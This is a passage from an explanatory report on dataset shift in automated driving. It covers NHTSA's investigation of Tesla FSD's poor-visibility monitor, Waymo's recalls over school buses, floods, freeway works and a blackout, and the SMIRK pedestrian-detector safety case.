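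In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitor failed together. In the landing study, strong noise similarly disabled both the network and the monitor, which relied on the network's output. NHTSA has not published how Tesla's monitor works, so it is unclear whether it failed for the same reason.

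The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, and the public documents don't give the number of drives in which FSD operated in fog or glare and warned the driver in time.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier warning might still have come too late to prevent them. NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis with a second document under the same title, citing concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents.

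Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Engineers also cannot retrain or test a monitor on failures they have not found. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), a separate audit, describes numerous crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash, though most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of it. The audit covers all of Tesla's reports under that order, not just those involving poor visibility.

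Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either redacted or requests for redaction. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that, in a lawsuit by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for data on the operational design domain (ODD).

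### How early a warning has to come

For the driver to prevent a crash, the software must detect that the images are poor, and the warning must get the driver's attention while there is still time to brake. A delay in either step leaves the driver less time to brake.

Suppose a car travels at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle on a dry road. With the friction coefficient of 0.8 used earlier, full braking slows it by 7.85 metres per second every second, so it needs about 60 metres to stop. If the driver needs a time r to react, the warning must come at least

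r + 30.6 / (2 × 7.85) ≈ r + 1.9 seconds

before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds needs 3.4 seconds of warning, and one who takes 3 seconds needs 4.9. These reaction times are assumptions, not measurements of Tesla drivers. The table shows how fast the car would be going at impact.

| Warning before impact | Driver brakes after 1.5 s | Driver brakes after 3 s |
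|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 110 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 2 s | 95 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 3 s | 53 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 4 s | No impact | 77 km/h |
| 5 s | No impact | No impact |

An alert one second before impact is too late to help either driver. If fog limits the view to 50 metres, even a perfect detector would find a stationary vehicle only 1.6 seconds ahead, and the car couldn't stop in time even if it braked at once. The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible. The quicker driver, who reacts in 1.5 seconds, could stop within 50 metres only from about 67 km/h or less. A vehicle moving in the same direction at 60 km/h is easier to avoid, because the 50-metre gap closes in 3.6 seconds and this driver needs 2.4.

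In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system actually takes to recognize an obscured area after it first comes into view, how long passes between recognition and the alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize at all.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who has looked away from the screen can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow message, so the change could have lengthened reaction times. NHTSA hasn't claimed that it did, but in its letter it also asks why Tesla made the change and what tests Tesla ran of the effect on drivers.

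One possible reason is that the old alert sounded too often. False alarms are a problem here, as they are with the aircraft monitors. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. On the day of the letter, NHTSA also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

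Reaction time also depends on what drivers believe the system can do. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA suspected that drivers might not realize they were responsible for choosing the ODD. An FSD driver has to decide whether the fog is too thick, whereas the aircraft designers had set limits in advance. In the 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

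Some drivers may be unable to take over. After a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed.

### Unfamiliar images and missing information

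A detector may miss a vehicle in fog or glare because it has not learned what vehicles look like in such images. If the image still contains enough information to find the vehicle, more training data can help, as it did for the networks tested in fog on Swiss roads. But the image may contain too little information, which calls for a different remedy. In both cases, the detector's output can be the same, showing an empty road where there is a vehicle.

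Suppose a camera sensor can record brightness up to 10,000 units. Next to a low sun, the sky has a brightness of 40,000 and the side of a white lorry 20,000. The sensor records 10,000 for both, so that part of the image is the same with or without the lorry. If 2% of such white patches hide a lorry, a network trained on a million of them can learn that probability but not which patches hide one. If it always answers "no lorry", it is right 98% of the time but misses every lorry.

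More data could still improve the monitor. A network can learn to treat white patches as unknown instead of empty, and an unknown patch would be a good reason to slow down and warn the driver. If the lorry is missing from one frame, the car may have detected it two seconds earlier, or a shorter exposure may reveal it. At one-eighth of the exposure, the sensor would record 5,000 for the sky and 2,500 for the lorry, although darker parts of the scene would become noisier.

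Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA is still asking for a technical description, but the name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. If so, the benefit depends on where the information was lost. If the software that produces the picture turns every reading above 5,000 into pure white, readings of 6,000 and 8,000 look the same in the picture but remain different in the raw data, so a network could use the difference. If the sensor itself has reached its limit, as with the lorry, the raw readings are the same too.

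Fog removes information gradually. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon has fallen to 5%. At twice that distance, the contrast is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A picture with 256 levels of brightness can't show this reliably, because the difference is less than one level. In raw data with 4,096 levels, the difference would be about ten levels, which a network could use if the noise were low enough. This advantage disappears at greater distances.

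NHTSA has not said which kind of failure occurred in the nine crashes, but it asks about both. For two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asks how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses there were. It also asks how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and whether photon-counting would have helped in each crash.

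Describing these crashes as dataset shift is therefore an interpretation, and NHTSA has not published findings that test it. The crashes would fit covariate shift if Tesla's training data contained few images with strong glare. If the data contained millions, the system performed badly in a familiar condition, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might score the image as normal even though nobody could find the vehicle in it.

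### What a second kind of sensor changes

Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. Sunlight doesn't interfere with it, and fog and dust weaken its signal much less than they weaken light. Tesla removed the front radar from new cars in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars. NHTSA says Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began moving away from radar.

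Suppose in glare the camera misses one vehicle in 20 and the radar misses one in 10. If they fail independently and the car reacts when either detects something, it misses only one in 200. If the radar also misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses, the car misses one in 40. A second camera facing the sun would probably help less than the radar, because the glare would affect both cameras.

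Braking when either sensor detects a vehicle also increases false alarms. If the camera reports a vehicle on 1% of empty stretches and the radar on 2%, the car would brake needlessly on almost 3%. Braking only when both sensors detect a vehicle would cut false alarms to 0.02% if the sensors' errors were independent, but the car would then miss 14.5% of vehicles in glare, more than with either sensor alone.

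Musk publicly defended using cameras alone. He argued that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced" the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. In private messages that Electrek published, he accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek says such radar is now widely available.

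His objection is reasonable for a crude radar that often mistakes a road sign for a stopped car. But a sensor that adds noise on a clear day may supply most of the useful information when the cameras face the sun. A fair test would compare cameras alone with cameras and radar, separately in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any such validation from before or after the 2021 change.

Radar could also help the monitor. If radar measures a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera system reports an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down or warn the driver before anyone has labelled an image. This check can work even when the camera image looks normal. Radar would not let the car continue normally without its cameras, though, because it can't detect painted lane markings or the colour of traffic lights. Lidar can also supply an independent measurement,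 but it uses light, which fog scatters, so Jalopnik is too optimistic when it groups lidar with radar as little affected by poor visibility.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has requested the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it "almost certainly" shows that radar detects situations that cameras miss.

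### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that FSD is much safer than ordinary driving. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's recent figures for North America. Cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, which Tesla defines as one where an airbag deployed. Tesla's estimate for the average US car was about 699,000 miles, so FSD appears to be seven or eight times safer. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as emergency braking, travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision. This comparison is fairer because the cars are similar, and it reduces FSD's advantage to 2.4 to 2.7 times.

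US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized the figures in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that draws on a Reuters investigation. They object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. The average US car is also older than the average Tesla. Tesla may receive no data if a severe crash destroys the car's communications. It also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably matters less for motorway crashes like the one in the table, because a car braking hard on a dry road would stop within five seconds.

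Even a correct average would not show how safe FSD is in fog or glare. Suppose that 1% of FSD miles are in very poor visibility, that the crash rate there is ten times higher than elsewhere, and that the overall average is 5.4 million miles per collision. FSD would then average about 5.9 million miles per collision in good visibility and about 590,000 in poor visibility. People also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need their crash rate in the same fog. The mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by driving mode and car model but not by weather, so Tesla's answer to that question alone could not give the crash rate in fog for either FSD or people.

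Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer all 24 questions in the letter. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to September 23 in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the questions about photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and false detections. The question about the yellow alert and the missing chime kept its August deadline. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and in October 2026 Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis.

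## Waymo robotaxis and school buses, floods, road works and a blackout

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. A Tesla driver has to take over when FSD can't handle a situation, but a Waymo car has to respond itself by slowing down, pulling over, or stopping and sending a question to a remote worker. The service has grown quickly. It provided more than half a million trips a week by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). By November it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

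This growth brought the cars into four situations they had rarely encountered. Three of them, involving school buses, floods and road works, led to federal recalls, in which Waymo changed the software or operating rules of cars it owns. The fourth, a blackout, led to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission.

### A software update and an old rule

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week, the agency thought it likely that similar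 incidents had happened before.

School districts had already counted cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 since the school year began, including one in which a student was still in the road.

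Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

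In these cases the car detected the bus and responded to it, but then made a mistake in planning. The dataset shift occurred inside the software, since the buses, their lights and the law had not changed. The planner takes predictions as part of its input, and their distribution changed when Waymo replaced the method that produced them. The rule about priority vehicles had worked with the old predictions, but that was no longer good evidence that it would work with the new ones. Updating one component can therefore weaken the evidence that another, unchanged component is reliable.

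This explanation may not cover every case. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 25 cases the two districts counted, though the figures cover different periods. The start of the school year would also have increased violations, because cars that had met almost no school buses in July now met them every weekday. Waymo's engineers did find a specific fault when they investigated the increase, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the public documents don't show what share of the violations it caused.

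### Why the fix is hard to confirm

Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin district still reported a 20th citation by December 1. The district had asked Waymo to suspend service while buses were picking up and dropping off students, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Violations continued into 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on March 25.

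The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes a January 12 case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

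The weather was clear, the road dry and the light good, so a shift in conditions is an unlikely explanation. The car had stopped and sent an appropriate query, but the fallback answered it incorrectly. The NTSB has not yet determined why.

A second opinion from a reliable person may still leave too much risk. Suppose a car's software gives a 95% probability that the signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. If the software's errors and the workers' errors are independent, the odds after a "No" are

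(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.19

This leaves a 16% probability that the signals are active. A designer could reasonably accept that risk when predicting whether a parked van will move, but not when children may be crossing.

The November update could not have prevented the January case, because it corrected a different fault. To test an update, engineers can replay recorded encounters and check that the car now stays stopped. This shows that the old trigger no longer makes the car move, but it doesn't cover causes that have not yet been recorded.

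Counting violations on the road is a slow way to test whether an update worked. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. If citations came at random and the update had no effect, the chance of two weeks without one would be about 4%. The chance would be 19% if the update had halved the rate and 52% if it had prevented four violations in five. Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been poor evidence that the problem was gone, especially since one of the first two weeks after the update included Thanksgiving.

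In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported violations had occurred after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had further improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. About 20 school weeks had passed since then, in which the old rate would have produced more than 30 citations. If districts kept recording violations as before, the cars have almost certainly improved. But the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the November update rather than later changes, or that the remaining rate is zero.

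### Water that the car had detected

Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026. On April 4, an empty car became stranded in floodwater there. On April 20, another empty car drove onto a flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the second car identified a flood that might be impassable, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and then "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022, so the flaw had probably existed for years before heavy storms in a new city exposed it. Dataset shift helps explain why the failure occurred in 2026, but the immediate fault was that the car slowed down when it should have stopped.

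A shift could also have made a formerly sensible decision wrong. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of muddy water much better than its depth. If driving into a deep flood is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily on a fast road, a car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 2%. It should therefore drive on slowly in a dry city where one in 100 patches of muddy water is deep, but stop during a Texas storm where one in five is, even though the water looks the same. This would be label shift, and the remedy would be to adjust for the new frequency of deep water. Waymo hasn't published how its software makes this choice, so this explanation is only a possibility.

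A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows a plainer design error. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. People were already crossing roads away from crosswalks every day when Uber built the system, so the engineers' assumption was false from the start. Waymo's engineers had provided a response to floodwater, but it was too weak.

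Waymo's first remedy was to restrict the operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the accident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In the diagram by Hodge and colleagues, this shrinks C, the conditions in which the system may operate, but does not change M, the part the model has mastered. A company can restrict the ODD within hours, whereas Waymo was still developing the software remedy when it filed the recall.

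The restriction works only if someone recognizes the danger before the car reaches the water, and a sudden storm can flood a road that seemed safe based on the forecast. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April limits had not been strict enough.

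### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in late 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recounts that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo suspended freeway service the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

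Of the four situations, road works give the best grounds for diagnosing dataset shift, but the kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the camera image, signs and cones make a closed ramp look different from an open one, but the correct response to those signs has not changed. A car that misses them may have had too few similar examples in training, which would be covariate shift. If the car relies on a map, the input is its location, and the correct action there changes from "enter" to "keep out" when the road crew closes the ramp. This is concept shift, and the car can't detect it from the map alone.

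Better information about closures corrects the car's map when a highway agency has announced the work and the crew follows the plan. If the plan is late or wrong, the car still has to recognize the closure from the cones.

According to Waymo, its software in the Bay Area events "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A car that detects the cones but gives priority to another hazard has the same sort of problem as one that drives past a school bus to avoid obstructing it, and training on more images of cones would not correct that problem. Waymo's new software therefore addressed both faults, and it also slows the car when it may already be in a construction zone.

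Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Human drivers vary more, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next may well not. Seven incursions at one closure in a day are therefore weaker evidence of a high overall failure rate than seven spread across different closures would be, although the construction crew still has to deal with all seven.

Waymo began to reopen freeway service on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from freeways because the "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard. Waymo also restricted freeway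 driving in its other markets. It said that the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but it has not published how much evidence would be enough. Several months without a reported incident may not be enough, because 19 weeks passed between the reopening and the November incursions.

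### When many cars ask for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes stops and sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go.

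In its reply to the commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable problems at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A simple model shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every five minutes and request confirmation at one in ten of them, for a total of 16 requests a minute. Ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per answer can handle 20 requests a minute, so hardly any cars wait.

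Now suppose the cars ask at one signal in five. If all 800 were moving, they would send 32 requests a minute, 12 more than the workers can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. That happens when 500 cars are moving and 300 are standing still, and each request then waits

300 / 20 = 15 minutes

With these invented numbers, doubling the requests increases the delay from about half a minute to a quarter of an hour. Real traffic would probably be worse, because stopped cars also hold up others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote workers who treat each car separately may then release one that another car is still blocking.

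Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, about two for every car in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to move it. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold. The agency warns that its records probably miss many cases because its staff had more urgent work than documenting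 them.

The blackout was an example of dataset shift at the level of the whole fleet. Waymo had planned for individual dark signals, but the outage raised the share of signals that were dark, just as a new schedule changed the share of night frames for the pedestrian detector. The failure was in remote assistance, which had enough capacity only if cars needed help at different times. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

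Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The alert is a drift test on a data stream, and is convenient because each request already identifies the kind of problem. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Neither change guarantees enough remote workers for an event that causes a different kind of request, such as an earthquake. The city therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them.

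### How the remedies compare

Waymo used four kinds of remedy, often in combination.

| Remedy | Where Waymo used it | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | School buses, freeway works | 18 days for the buses, about six weeks for the freeways | May miss other causes or add new faults |
| Tighter weather limits | Floods | Same day | Depends on forecasts |
| Changed maps | Floods, marked blackout regions | Same day for the floods | Covers only known hazards |
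| Suspended service | Floods, freeways, blackout | About an hour in the blackout, a day for the freeways | No service while it lasts |

The times run from the decision to issue the bus update, the second freeway suspension, the flood accident and the surge in requests.

New software is the only one of the four that can make a car handle the situation better wherever it arises. It also requires the most new evidence, because earlier tests were run on different software. The school-bus fault came from an update meant to improve the system.

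Operating limits and maps are meant to keep the car away from conditions that trigger the flaw, without fixing the flaw itself. This is a sound temporary measure if someone can tell in advance where or when those conditions will occur. Weather warnings and construction schedules provide some of this information. School buses have no comparable area to avoid, but they run at known hours, which is why the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service during those hours in the morning and afternoon.

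Suspending service is the surest way to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't take effect at once. In the blackout, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars still had to get off the streets. Suspension also produces no evidence about how the cars would have behaved. After the California ban, Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets engineers observe failures while a person can still intervene.

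### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo argues in its defence that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. Waymo's figures have since covered 170 million miles, and by November 2026 it claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

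Waymo's researchers have also compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, in a peer-reviewed journal article titled *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Matching cities and road types makes the comparison fairer than one with a national average, although most of the data and the authors came from Waymo.

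The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

The four situations also caused little physical harm. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and nobody was in the two San Antonio cars. In the January case in Austin, the human drivers behaved no better than the robotaxi. A serious argument against the district's request to suspend service during bus hours is that some passengers would probably have travelled instead with human drivers, who crash more often on average.

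An average over all miles supports that argument for the mix of roads and conditions in which the cars have driven. But like Tesla's average, it can hide a high crash rate in a rare condition. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and human drivers crash at the same rate there as elsewhere. Let a robotaxi crash at one-fifth of the human rate on all other miles, but at 100 times the human rate near the buses. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

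0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.21

The robotaxi would have 79% fewer crashes than human drivers instead of 80%. No one could detect the problem from the total, even though the robotaxi would be far more dangerous than a human driver near a school bus. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are anything like this bad near buses, but a good average can't rule it out.

The peer-reviewed comparison covers only surface streets, so it also excludes freeway construction zones. Crash rates leave out harm that involves no crash, so the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in San Francisco doesn't count against Waymo in any of these figures.

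Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it is known that its cars are breaking a traffic law, and mentions safety drivers as an alternative to a full suspension. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report includes no figures. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require the number of violations per stopped bus for each. Waymo could count the stopped buses its cars meet. Cameras on the Austin buses already record vehicles that pass illegally, but someone would also have to count the human drivers who stopped.

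## A safety case for a pedestrian detector and what new conditions do to it

California has not said how much evidence Waymo needs before its cars can return to the freeways. Engineers normally set out such evidence in a safety case, but they rarely publish one in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. It gives the whole safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system from a Swedish research project. The team also published the software and 185 GB of images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

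The pedestrian detector's safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) of the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. An AMLAS safety case is a tree whose top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. More specific claims support the top claim, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Assumptions and descriptions of the context appear beside the claims that depend on them.

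AMLAS builds the safety case in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For SMIRK, these stages produced 34 documents and data sets. Several claims in the safety case hold only if the car drives in conditions like those in the tests.

### From two hazards to a list of requirements

SMIRK combines a radar with a camera and works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to collision.
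2. If that time is below 4 seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. A few fixed rules check that the result is plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the result passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake when there is none, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing about ghost braking, and the car behind may run into the braking car, as *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, points out. Rating a missed pedestrian as easier to control assumes that the driver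 is watching the road, but a driver who relies on the system may not be.

These hazards led the developers to require that SMIRK as a whole brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. They divided this requirement into two for the learned component, which must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below 4 seconds and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

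The second requirement works well if no pedestrian is unfamiliar. A pedestrian who looks unlike those in the training data is both unfamiliar and a reason to brake, so the two requirements conflict.

Whether the 4-second limit leaves enough time to stop depends on the road surface. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds. With the friction coefficients used earlier, it needs about 24 metres to stop on a dry road and 96 on packed snow. At that speed on snow, SMIRK would brake too late for the car to stop before reaching a pedestrian standing in the road, even if it detected the person perfectly.

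Snow is outside the operational design domain (ODD), which the developers kept very small so that they could complete every part of the argument. The ODD consists of single-lane asphalt roads through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The requirements cover only upright people, not those sitting or lying on the road.

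### The data and the test results

The team generated all its images in the simulator. Each of eight human figures crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scenarios that varied in speed, angle and distance. Five geometric shapes, each in 20 scenarios, represented objects that should not trigger braking. The car stood still while the team recorded these images.

The developers trained the detector on images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and a cylinder. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, which engineers from another company performed. This is a stricter test than a random split because it includes a small, deliberate covariate shift in what pedestrians look like. But the road, weather and light were practically the same in every image, so the test could not measure the effect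 of changing them.

The verification gave these results, first for the detector alone and then for the detector with its autoencoder monitor:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
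| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The developers had set the detector's confidence threshold to keep false detections within 0.1% on the development data. The new figures and shapes looked only slightly different, but the rate on them was 0.21%, so the detector alone failed the requirement. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, which brought the rate far below the limit.

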